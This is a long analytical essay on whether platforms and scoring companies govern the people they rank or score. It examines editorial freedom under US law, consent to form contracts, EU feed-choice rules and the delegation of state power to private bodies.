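Whether a system adapts to each person is a poor test of whether it governs them. The bookshop adapts its suggestions to each customer and governs nobody. A credit score cutoff of 620 treats everyone alike, yet it can prevent a person from borrowing. Adaptiveness matters more for how people can respond to a company's power. Two users who see different feeds will find it hard to notice that the company has treated them differently. But a company that can change its system at will cannot blame the result on impersonal market forces.

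Scale makes power a public concern, but power over one person does not depend on scale. A village's only landlord may have great power over a single tenant. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes the degree of power over each person from its scope (how much of life it covers) and its concentration (how many people it covers). He points out that a tiny influence on each voter could decide an election in an evenly divided country. A company with that ability would have great power over the electorate despite having little over any one voter.

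The best test of whether a company governs people is how hard it is for them to leave. This explains why the bookshop is harmless and a shared credit cutoff is not, and why one formula can govern a full-time driver more than a part-time one. By the same test, a supermarket chain governs a jam maker who sells it most of her output and so has to accept its terms, but not shoppers, who can usually go to another shop. That result is reasonable, given that Britain has had an official since 2013 to police how the largest supermarkets treat their direct suppliers.

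## The company's right to choose

A company could admit that it has power over people who cannot easily leave and still deny that it owes them a say in how it ranks or scores. Its defenders can argue that the company owns the service and may set the terms, that ranking other people's speech is itself speech, and that a score is only an opinion, which others may ignore.

### Ownership

The company built the service with its own money, and nobody could have complained if it had built nothing. The company also pays for its mistakes. In the earlier lending example, the lower cutoff lost the lender money if defaults were costly enough, so members of the public who voted for that cutoff would be spending the lender's money.

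This argument easily covers the bookshop, because the owner paid for the stock and the website, and customers can ignore suggestions they dislike. It is weaker where the service depends on what other people own or make. A ride-hailing company owns its app, but drivers usually supply the cars. Similarly, users write the posts on Facebook, although Meta owns the servers. A landlord may be entitled to choose a tenant because he owns the flat, but the company that screens applicants owns no part of it.

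Owning something also doesn't settle how much power the owner may have over people who depend on it. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain elevators, which nine firms controlled and which handled much of the region's grain because it had no other route. American lenders and landlords have had to obey anti-discrimination laws for about fifty years, and they still own their businesses. Ownership seems to mean that outsiders need a good reason to interfere. They have no such reason in the bookshop's case, but they might if every lender used the same cutoff.

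Some critics would treat platforms as common carriers, businesses such as railways that must serve any customer. Justice Clarence Thomas urged lower courts in 2024 to consider the idea. It suits decisions about who can have an account better than decisions about ranking, because a platform can give everyone an account but cannot put every post first.

### Editorial freedom

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits government interference with speech, and American courts have long applied it to people who select what others say. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. In 1995 it let the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade exclude a gay and lesbian group, although they had admitted almost everyone else. But a shopping mall had to let people hand out leaflets, and law schools had to admit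 military recruiters, because neither was expressing anything by hosting them. Owners who host other people's speech therefore get the same protection as editors only if they are expressing something themselves.

In 2021 Texas barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida passed a similar law. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases on both laws back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained why Texas would probably lose over Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The companies apply their own rules to those feeds, including rules on hate speech and election falsehoods. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech in one quarter of 2021. By choosing what to remove, label or demote, a company gives its feed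 a distinct character, as an editor does with a newspaper. Five justices joined this part of the opinion, though Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court did not need it to decide the case.

In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, explained in a separate opinion why these might be different. If people at a company decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. If an algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts she will like, it is less clear that any person has chosen a message. Barrett had the same doubt about a company that uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the tool to identify them.

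Ashkhen Kazaryan's *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025) called Barrett's exception "narrow and mostly theoretical" because people design the algorithms and set their priorities. Courts have since taken the exception more seriously.

### Feeds that follow the user

California passed a law in 2024 that stops platforms from using minors' data to personalise their feeds unless a parent agrees. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and X, sued. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described a spectrum from algorithms that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences back to them. It said an algorithm that only gives people what they appear to want "probably is not expressive". The judges did not place any company on the spectrum because they would have needed evidence about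 each company's feed. They blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors because it restricted what a platform could tell minors about a post.

Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila, of the federal trial court in San Jose, ruled against them in an *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Each company had argued that its feed conveys roughly the message "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that the companies leave "this" blank and let a formula fill it in from the user's data. Cat videos in someone's feed, for example, don't reflect the executives' opinion of cats. He called such a feed "merely a mirror", and found that the companies had also not shown that choosing engagement as the objective was expressive. He considered moderation different because a ban on hate speech expresses a moral judgment.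 California's law did not restrict moderation.

This was a preliminary ruling, and the companies have appealed. Davila also refused to suspend the law during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California was still defending the law before the Ninth Circuit in October.

Davila's mirror describes a feed's predictions better than it describes the weights, which the company has to choose. Facebook weighted comments far above likes because it wanted conversation rather than passive viewing. That looks like a judgment about what deserves attention, close to the kind an editor makes.

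West, Novelli and colleagues argue in *Recommender Systems as Commercial Speech* that personalised ranking is "not expressive but predictive", because the choices behind it aim to capture attention. That seems right about a feed built purely to maximise watch time, since a company that will show anything that keeps people watching has no view about what they should watch. A feed that favours local reporting or conversation has a better claim to being expressive. Most large feeds probably fall in between, which is why the Ninth Circuit wanted evidence about each one.

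West and colleagues would let governments regulate profit-seeking recommendations as commercial speech, a category that includes advertising and gets weaker protection. But newspapers also choose stories to sell copies, and that doesn't make their front pages advertisements. The proposal fits a shop's product suggestions best, so it would weaken the harmless bookshop's editorial defence more than the feed's. California's law avoids this result by exempting sites where users interact only through sales and reviews.

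To claim an editor's freedom to choose its weights, a company has to say that they express its values. It can't then tell the people affected that the weights are technical settings with nothing to discuss.

### An editor's liability

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 mostly protects platforms from the liability that newspapers can face for what they print. Under this law, nobody may treat a platform as the publisher of what someone else has written or filmed. Kazaryan describes two 2019 rulings in which federal appeals courts applied this protection to algorithmic recommendations.

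The Third Circuit took a different view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. The court reasoned from *Moody* that if ranking is a platform's own expression, recommending the video was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. It allowed much of her mother's lawsuit to continue. The judges suggested that they might have ruled differently if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

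The Third Circuit treated TikTok's feed as speech, Judge Davila found that it probably was not, and TikTok lost both times. Platforms can reply that they are entitled to both First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity, since Section 230 exists to shield a publisher's choices about other people's material. The older rulings support that reading, and platforms, unlike newspapers, would have to check millions of items a day. The position is less attractive morally, because it would give platforms an editor's freedom without the responsibility that normally comes with it.

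Other plaintiffs have challenged the product's design. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit turned away Meta's early appeal in a large group of lawsuits over social media addiction. It held that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

### Scores as opinions

PageRank was Google's measure of a website's importance. In 2002 Google cut the score of Search King, an Oklahoma company whose business included selling advertising on highly ranked sites. Search King sued, and a federal court dismissed the case the following year. The court held that PageRank was Google's opinion of a website's significance and that nobody could prove that opinion false.

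This argument is strong. A free society lets people form low opinions of one another and share them, as a former employer might in a reference. If scoring companies could not give their opinions, lenders and landlords might rely more on hunches, which could be worse for applicants.

American courts give less protection to reports on private matters than to those on public issues. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five customers that a building contractor was bankrupt. The Supreme Court upheld $350,000 in damages, and the lead opinion stressed that the report concerned no public issue and went to only a few businesses. Although that case involved a factual error rather than a score, a tenant score is just as private. Since 1970, federal law has also required agencies that report on consumers to investigate disputes and take reasonable steps to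 be accurate.

A score can be an opinion and still decide an outcome if the people using it treat it as final. A tennis umpire who calls a ball out is giving an opinion about where it landed, but the call ends the point because everyone has agreed to abide by it. SafeRent's score likewise decided Mary Louis's rental application because the building's managers would not override it.

A lender that refuses Ms Ortiz because her score is below its threshold is acting, not just expressing an opinion about her credit. Removing a driver for low ratings is also an action by the company, even though each rating is a passenger's opinion. The opinion argument is therefore a scoring company's strongest defense when its customers use their own judgment, but it doesn't protect a lender's cutoff. It fits the bookshop well because a reader can ignore a suggestion that she might like another novel.

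### What the state may not dictate

Even if the editorial argument is right and no American government may tell X how much weight to give a reply, X might still owe its users a say, because the First Amendment limits what governments may do to X and doesn't settle what X owes other people. Similarly, American courts will not let the state choose a church's minister, but many congregations elect theirs. A pastor who cancelled the election could not justify it by pointing out that the government may not appoint pastors.

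The church example shows only that anyone who thinks nobody is owed a say needs a further argument. It does not prove that X's users are owed a vote, because a congregation has members and its own rules for choosing a minister, while X's terms give users no such role.

The majority in *Moody* recalled that the 1974 court had felt some sympathy for the complaint that a few media empires could manipulate public opinion. But it rejected the remedy, writing that "However imperfect the private marketplace of ideas, here was a worse proposal", in which a government would decide when speech was unbalanced and then force speakers to correct it.

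That fear is reasonable. The governor of Texas accused the companies of silencing conservatives when he signed the state's law. Officials who controlled ranking weights could make criticism hard to find without banning it, for example by ordering a change like Meta's demotion of news just before an election.

Governments can also affect speech indirectly. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* that platforms facing liability for illegal posts tend to remove lawful ones as well, to be safe. Ecuador's government, for example, used bogus copyright notices to get American platforms to take down critical reporting and videos of police brutality. Keller adds that a law requiring platforms to demote lawful posts would be no easier to defend in court than a ban, because the Supreme Court examines burdens on speech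 as strictly as prohibitions.

A government may also try to change who owns a platform. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. Aziz Huq (2025), in *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity*, warns that a broad reading of that decision might allow extensive state control over social media. NetChoice similarly complains that California's law on minors' feeds "gives the government more power over how legal speech is shared online". That complaint is weaker, because the California law favours no viewpoint and parents can waive it.

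People who fear government control of the weights must believe the weights matter, so they also have reason to worry about company control. Government control would usually be more dangerous, since a government also has police and prosecutors. But some reformers would give the decision to citizens who answer to neither the government nor the company. Government control is also much less dangerous for scores than for rankings, because a state that limits what a tenant-screening company may count against an applicant gains little power over public debate.

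### Which remedies survive

The editorial argument rules out some remedies for feeds in the United States and leaves others open.

| Remedy for a feed | Likely result under the First Amendment |
|---|---|
| A public procedure that the company adopts voluntarily | Safe, because no government compels it |
| Competition or privacy law | Probably safe if it ignores viewpoint |
| A limit on how fast any post can spread | Possibly safe, for the same reason |
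| A duty to publish facts, such as the main weights | Probably safe if the burden is modest |
| A duty to explain every removal or demotion | Doubtful |
| Compulsory public comment before a ranking change | Doubtful if the feed applies editorial standards, less so if it only follows users |
| An order to balance viewpoints | Almost certainly invalid |

Editorial freedom has never been absolute. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that cable companies must carry local television stations, because its purpose was to preserve local broadcasting, not to change the mix of opinions. Rules about data may also hold up fairly well in court. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted much of an injunction against another California law, which governs how platforms collect and use minors' data, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026).

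Laws that require disclosure are legally safer than laws that control a company's choices, but courts can still strike them down. Under the test in *Moody*, a duty to explain decisions is invalid if it unduly burdens expression. One appeals court had thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would be too great a burden, while another had thought that platforms could simply expand the complaints process they already ran. In the first round of the California case, Judge Davila blocked a requirement that platforms report each year how many minors use them, and the state did not appeal.

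Compulsory public comment would raise a harder problem, because a court would surely strike down a law that made a newspaper announce each change of editorial line and answer objections before adopting it. A company that applies its own standards to its feed could challenge a comment requirement on the same grounds. A voluntary procedure avoids this problem, but the company can drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

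These limits matter much less for the lender, the screening company and the ride-hailing company. Barrett noted in *Moody* that a function gets First Amendment protection only if it is inherently expressive, and she named Uber among the platforms that would need a separate analysis. Removing a driver for low ratings or refusing a loan expresses very little, so the editorial argument gives a legislature hardly any reason not to require a public procedure for those decisions. The First Amendment does not restrict governments outside the United States, even when they regulate feeds, and West and colleagues note that the EU already requires platforms to describe the parameters behind their recommendations.

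## Whether people have consented

Opening a Facebook account is voluntary and requires clicking to accept Meta's terms. If that click amounts to consent, Meta can answer every complaint about its ranking by saying that the user agreed to it. Macneil (1984) explains in *Bureaucracy and Contracts of Adhesion* that liberal political theory allows only two justifications for applying rules to people: they agreed to the rules individually, or a democratic state adopted the rules on their behalf. No legislature adopted the weights in Facebook's ranking system, so Meta needs individual consent to justify them.

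### What makes consent bind

Consent can be express, tacit or hypothetical. People give express consent by saying yes or signing an agreement. They give tacit consent through their conduct, or by staying silent when silence counts as agreement. Hypothetical consent is the consent they would give if asked, usually assuming they were well informed. A surgeon relies on it when she operates on an unconscious patient.

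Hypothetical consent gives a company's rules the weakest support, because nobody has agreed to anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. His willingness to sell on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to take the painting for $100 on Wednesday. If a company says its users would approve of its formula if they understood it, the company may have good reason to think the formula is fair, but it doesn't have their consent.

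Even express consent binds only under certain conditions. A woman who agrees to lend her neighbour her car on Saturday has to know roughly what she is agreeing to, so her agreement doesn't count if he hid a plan to race it. She needs a real alternative, which she lacks if he is also her boss and hints that refusing would cost her the job. Her agreement has a definite object, since it covers Saturday and not the whole summer. And if the loan becomes a weekly habit, she must be able to end it. (A mortgage binds people for decades, but the borrower knows from the start what she will owe or how the bank will calculate it.)

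Few people ever swear allegiance to a government, so John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people tacitly consent to a government's laws by enjoying any part of its territory, even if they only lodge there for a week or travel on the highway. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared saying that the peasant consents by staying to saying that a man consents to a ship captain's rule by remaining on board, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would have to jump into the sea to leave.

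Hume argued that a man carried onto a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard, since he would drown if he left. Most Facebook users chose to join and can leave without grave harm. Hume's example fits a rental applicant better if every local landlord uses the same score, because she never chose to be scored and can avoid it only by giving up on a flat.

In the 1970s the philosopher A. John Simmons worked out when silence amounts to consent. In his example, a chairman tells his board that he is moving the next meeting and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members have consented because they know he is asking for their agreement, they have a reasonable time to object, they know when that time ends, and they can object easily and without serious harm to themselves.

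Clicking "I agree" passes most of these tests, but continuing to use a feed usually doesn't. Someone who kept scrolling while X gave "not interested" more weight was reading posts, and their scrolling didn't show that they agreed to the change.

Clicking to accept terms is also weak evidence of consent, because hardly anyone knows what the terms contain. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms included trick clauses, one of which demanded the user's first-born child as payment, and 98 percent of the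 students missed them.

Facebook's terms tell users little about ranking. They allow the company to order posts but don't list the weights it uses, so even a careful reader would not know how much a comment counts toward a post's ranking.

### Form contracts as private law

W. David Slawson, an American law professor, thought that unread contracts were a problem for democracy as well as for buyers. In *Standard Form Contracts and Democratic Control of Lawmaking Power* (1971), he estimated that standard forms made up more than 99 percent of all contracts. A contract is a kind of law, since courts enforce it. When both parties write it, everyone it governs has consented to it, but when thousands of buyers sign a seller's form without reading it, the seller has made law for them without their consent.

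Government agencies also make rules for people who never individually agreed to them, but a legislature gives an agency its power and courts check how the agency uses it. Slawson thought a modern economy needed form contracts and did not want to ban them. He wanted judges to review them much as they review an agency's rules, using standards that the seller had not written. *Unconscionability and Standardized Contracts* takes a similar view and calls the form contract "unchecked commercial legislation". If a whole industry uses the same terms, customers can't avoid them by shopping around. In an abstract that Public Citizen published, the law professor Aditi Bagchi describes such terms as "a form of mass private regulation".

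Slawson's argument applies even more strongly to a secret ranking formula, because a buyer could at least have read the form. But the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued in 1960 that a customer agrees specifically to the few terms she bargains over and gives blanket assent to the rest of the form, except for anything unreasonable or indecent. On that view, Facebook's users have agreed to any ranking that is not unreasonable or indecent.

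Hoffman (2023), in *Defeating the Empire of Forms*, wants courts to stop enforcing written forms for the cheapest purchases, but concedes that people still would not be choosing their own rules. The law's default rules would apply instead, and buyers have not individually accepted those either. Slawson could reply that the defaults have the collective consent that a seller's form lacks, because courts and legislatures made them.

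Rebecca Stone, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts that something is wrong with consumer contracts but doubts that Slawson's kind of argument identifies it. *A Democratic Conception of Consumer Contracts* (Stone, 2025) compares three accounts of the problem. Stone takes one of them, the private-lawmaking account, from Margaret Jane Radin, who wrote decades after Slawson. If sellers are lawmakers, better consent from buyers will not solve the problem, because contract law lets each side pursue its own interests and lawmakers are supposed to serve everyone. Somebody who acts for the public would have to control the terms instead.

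Stone objects that judges and officials know much less than sellers do about what buyers want and what each term costs to provide. She also denies that a seller does anything wrong just by writing the terms without the buyer. Buyers have little time or expertise, so they have good reason to leave the details to a seller they can trust. In her view, the terms should fairly represent the seller and its customers, not the public at large.

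The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Consumer Contracts* instead treats these agreements as genuine contracts with a defective procedure. Sellers must tell buyers that the terms exist and give them a chance to read them, and courts look harder at terms buyers tend not to notice. A defender could say that buyers knowingly take the risk of bad terms, but Stone replies that this is unlike an ordinary risk. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire can't complain about the premiums, but a buyer who discovers unexpectedly bad terms can complain, because the seller wrote them. She also hasn't given the seller authority to write them. A law that only prevents nasty surprises gives her no reason to believe that the seller had her interests in mind.

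On Stone's own account, the democratic conception, an agreement is morally valid if the parties try in good faith to find terms that are just to both of them, and the terms they reach are plausibly just. A seller can do most of the work of finding such terms for its customers if it takes their interests seriously and they consent on the understanding that it has. If the seller thinks only of profit, the agreement is not morally valid, even if the terms turn out to be harmless. Stone suggests that courts could read a promise of good faith into every consumer contract. She would also have courts stop enforcing clauses that undermine customers' collective pressure on sellers, such as bans on critical reviews.

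For a feed, this means the company's reasons for choosing its weights matter as much as the user's click. A company that knew its formula rewarded attacks, and kept it only because attacks held people's attention, could not rely on its users' consent. Stone's point about expertise also applies to feeds, since engineers know far more about ranking than officials do. That knowledge is a reason to let engineers draft the weights, but it doesn't follow that they should make the final decision.

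Good faith is harder to define when a company serves several groups, because a ranking weight that is fair to readers may be unfair to publishers. Stone also limits the promise of good faith to terms that affect only the parties to the contract, and says terms that affect outsiders may need different treatment. The private-lawmaking account is therefore more useful for people who have signed no contract.

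### Agreeing today to tomorrow's objective

Someone who joined Facebook in 2010 could not have agreed specifically to the 2018 points system, which did not yet exist. Meta could reply that she agreed to let it change the feed. People often agree to future changes without knowing the details, as when a new employee accepts that next year's tasks may differ from this year's. Such consent is real if the person can tell roughly what kind of change it covers. A tennis club member who accepts that the committee may change the opening hours has not agreed to keep paying fees if the committee turns the courts into a car park.

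By this standard, a user who wanted a feed of interesting posts has probably agreed to most changes in the weights. But a new objective can go beyond what she accepted. If a company switched from ranking posts by how much they would interest her to ranking them by how they would affect her vote, it would need to ask her again. Facebook's 2018 change was less drastic, since the feed still predicted people's reactions to posts. But the company kept the points system internal, so users could have known about the new objective without knowing how many points each reaction earned.

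American contract law offers some protection against unannounced changes to a contract's terms. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company had posted new terms on its website without telling a customer, who kept using the service for four years. The Ninth Circuit held that the new terms did not bind him, because customers have no duty to keep checking whether the other side has changed the contract. But the ruling does little to protect users of a feed, because a platform can change its ranking weights without changing its terms.

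Withdrawing can also be of little use when a company changes a rule after people have made commitments based on it. If a driver takes out a loan to buy a car when the rating cutoff is 4.5 and the company later raises it to 4.7, he can stop driving, but he still has to repay the loan.

### People who accepted no terms

A rental applicant may sign a form letting the landlord check her background. She has agreed to a search for her records, but not to how much an old debt will lower her score. The screening company may have bought those records from other companies that never asked her about scoring.

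| Person | What the person agreed to | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of Facebook's feed | Meta's terms | Knowledge of the weights |
| Small publisher on Facebook | Meta's terms | Knowledge of the weights, and often another route to readers |
| Full-time driver | The ride-hailing company's contract | A real alternative |
| Loan applicant | The lender's credit check | Any agreement on how the score works |
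| Rental applicant | At most, the landlord's background check | Any agreement on how the score works, and often a real alternative |
| Bookshop customer | Perhaps nothing | Nothing important, since the customer can ignore the suggestion |
| Voter with no Facebook account | Nothing | Any agreement at all, though the feed does not bind the voter |

The voter in the last row has agreed to less than anyone else but doesn't have the strongest complaint. Nobody asks the neighbours for permission before starting a newspaper, even though it may change how they vote. If everyone affected had to agree, any one of them could stop it. Bystanders can still complain if a feed harms them, but lack of consent matters most when someone decides an outcome that people can't avoid. The rental applicant has the strongest complaint if most local landlords use the score, because she can't avoid it and nobody asked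 her.

### Does continued use show agreement?

Billions of people keep returning to their feeds, and a company can say they would leave if they objected. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested a similar assumption with college students, using real payments to encourage honest answers. They asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They also asked how much students would value having everyone in their network, including themselves, deactivate together.

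In the 2023 version of their study, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that the average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave the platform while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. The average user therefore valued leaving TikTok with everyone else $87 more than leaving by themselves. The researchers call this a trap, in which many active users would rather the product did not exist.

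College students may feel left out more strongly than older users do. Wanting a month without TikTok is also different from wanting it gone permanently, and the questions were about the whole platform, not its ranking.

The answers also don't prove that the students hadn't consented. A parent may wish that nobody hired private tutors but still hire one so that her child can keep up, and her contract with the tutor is valid. But the experiment undermines the claim that people who stay must approve. It also measures the network effect in money and shows why leaving is a poor test of whether a user objects.

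### Refusing the ranking without leaving

Users would have a better alternative if they could reject a platform's ranking without losing their contacts. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), which studies the law's effect on advertising, concludes that users must also be able to turn off personalised advertisements.

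Meta offered a chronological feed, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the app returned to the feed based on profiling after the user closed it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep users' choice of feed and to make the option easier to find in several parts of its apps.

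*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's view that having to choose again at every visit caused "choice fatigue". The judges also refused to treat moving from one part of the app to another as a deliberate decision to return to profiling. Meta's design in effect relied on a weak form of tacit consent, and the court rejected it for much the same reason Simmons would have.

Meta appealed. It later dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would contest the finding in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), upheld the orders in March. It kept the penalty of €100,000 a day and doubled the maximum to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta had changed its apps for most Dutch users on 6 January, but about 4 percent had to wait for the changes until at least mid-March.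 Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported in August that Meta now seemed to be complying, and that it had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

The orders cover only the Netherlands. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, has complained that YouTube's version of the option is also hard to reach.

Fabbri asks whether people will use the choice once they have it. In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research that would cover how often users switch. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) found in documents from American lawsuits that often fewer than 2 percent of minors adopted other optional tools, such as screen-time limits, though a teenager who ignores those might still want a different feed. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people steer their recommendations, some participants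 turned personalisation off but later restored it because the unpersonalised feed was less relevant and engaging.

The option would have value even if few people used it. A user who knows that she can switch permanently in a few taps and prefers the profiled feed has come much closer to consenting to it than someone with no alternative, though she is still choosing between two formulas that Meta wrote.

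### Feeds that outsiders write

Since 2023, Bluesky, a social network with more than 45 million users, has let anyone publish a feed with their own ranking formula. Readers can switch feeds without losing contacts. Losing contacts is the main obstacle to leaving Facebook for someone who dislikes its ranking but has 200 friends there.

Most of these feeds have almost no audience. *Bluesky* (2024) counted 39,639 of them, and Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302. Bluesky doesn't reveal who subscribes to a feed, so they counted the people who had "liked" it. By that measure, only 49,069 feeds had any subscribers, the median feed among those had three, and 121 had more than 1,000.

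One exception is For You, which finds people who liked the same posts as the reader and shows what else they liked. Its creator, Spacecowboy, reports in *Serving the For You feed* that about 72,000 people load it each day. Roughly a million people a day like something on Bluesky, so For You may reach around 7 percent of active users, or a smaller share if many people read without liking anything. It runs on a gaming PC in Spacecowboy's living room and costs about $30 a month in electricity and fees.

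For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky, which Zhou and colleagues see as a sign that popular feeds still reproduce the big platforms' personalised ranking. Its popularity is some evidence for the companies' claim that people like such ranking. But For You's readers chose the feed and can drop it without losing anything, so they have consented to it in a way that Facebook's readers have not consented to Facebook's ranking.

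Bluesky still has more power than the people who write feeds for it. Its servers held 98.9 percent of users' data in 2024. Its own Discover feed has had better data than custom feeds on what people click and view, although Bluesky has begun to share more of that data with outsiders. Bluesky also does little to tell new users that custom feeds exist. The feed creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed were mostly unpaid hobbyists, some of whom could barely understand the filters that ran their own feeds.

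Suppliers benefit from this kind of choice only indirectly. A publisher can't pick its readers' feeds, but a low ranking in one feed hurts it less if many readers use others.

Choice does much less for people who are being scored, because landlords and lenders pick the scoring company. Letting applicants decide which score to show would have limited effect. With two agencies, everyone would show the higher score, and a lender that knew this would raise its cutoff. People whom one agency had badly underrated would gain, but those with similar scores from both could end up worse off.

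A reader can safely control her own feed because a bad choice mostly harms her. An applicant's score is different because someone else, such as a landlord, relies on it and may lose money if the applicant can pick a flattering one. This also makes opting out risky for the applicant. A reader who turns off profiling may get a duller feed, but a landlord may suspect that an applicant who refuses to be scored has something to hide, and rent the flat to someone else.

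## Delegation of power by the state

People obey many rules they never agreed to, such as speed limits, because a democratic state set them. A rental applicant who never agreed to be scored might have a similar reason to put up with it if an elected government had chosen the scoring system. A company could then defend its rules without anyone's individual consent by showing that the state had given it the job of making them.

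In delegation, one body gives another a power to make or apply rules. Suppose an elected town council, which has the right to close unsafe buildings, hires a company to inspect lifts. The council tells the company which safety standards to apply, and it can reverse an inspector's decision or end the contract. A landlord who is ordered to repair a lift can therefore trace the order back to councillors whom voters can remove. If the council lets the company write its own standards and gives up the power to overrule it, the landlord can no longer trace the order back to them. The council also cannot delegate a power it does not have, such as a right to search the landlord's home without a warrant.

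American judges apply similar conditions under the private nondelegation doctrine. The federal government may use help from private bodies, but it may not give them government power without supervising them.

### Coal, phone bills and racehorses

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two cases about coal. The first, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), concerned a law that let the largest producers negotiate wages and hours with mine workers and imposed the results on smaller producers too. A large producer could have ruined a small one by agreeing to wages the small one couldn't afford. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private businesses whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would govern.

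Congress tried again with boards of producers that could propose minimum prices but not set them. A federal commission could approve, reject or change each proposal. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

In 2025 the Court considered how closely an agency must review a private body's proposals. American phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. A private non-profit owned by an association of phone companies estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the companies' expected revenues. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these figures to set each company's share. If the expenses were $2 billion and the revenues $8 billion, for example, each company would owe about 25 cents per dollar of revenue. Overestimating the expenses by 10 percent would raise every company's payment by 10 percent.

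The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the non-profit's work. The Court replied in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* that an agency's approval is enough "regardless of how freely given". The Harvard Law Review's comment, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, lists the other controls that persuaded the majority: the FCC appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget and hears complaints about it afresh. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future of the Nondelegation Doctrine* reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but doubted that the Constitution contains a private nondelegation doctrine.

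This test is much easier to pass than the one European judges applied to SCHUFA. They treated its credit score as a decision because banks almost always followed it. The FCC could accept the non-profit's estimates every time and still count as the decision-maker, provided it was free to reject them. The American approach has some merit, since voters who dislike their phone bills know which agency to blame, and the agency can start rejecting estimates at any time. But the right to reject an estimate does little for the people who have to pay if no official has read it.

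Appeals courts disagree about how the test applies to horse racing. In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and track safety. At first the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the authority's views. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress responded by letting the FTC repeal or rewrite the authority's rules, and the appeals courts that have ruled since agree that this solved the problem with rulemaking.

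They still disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) ruled for the Fifth Circuit that the authority's enforcement powers are unconstitutional because it can investigate, search, fine and sue people without asking the FTC. By June 2026 the authority had published more than 3,300 enforcement rulings. One vet had forgotten that his trailer held two buckets of a newly banned substance, bought long before the ban. The authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. A judge at the FTC upheld the penalty, and the commissioners declined to review it. Duncan compares the authority to a group of car enthusiasts whom a city allows to stop and ticket speeding drivers. The mayor might later cancel a ticket, but Duncan argues that anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

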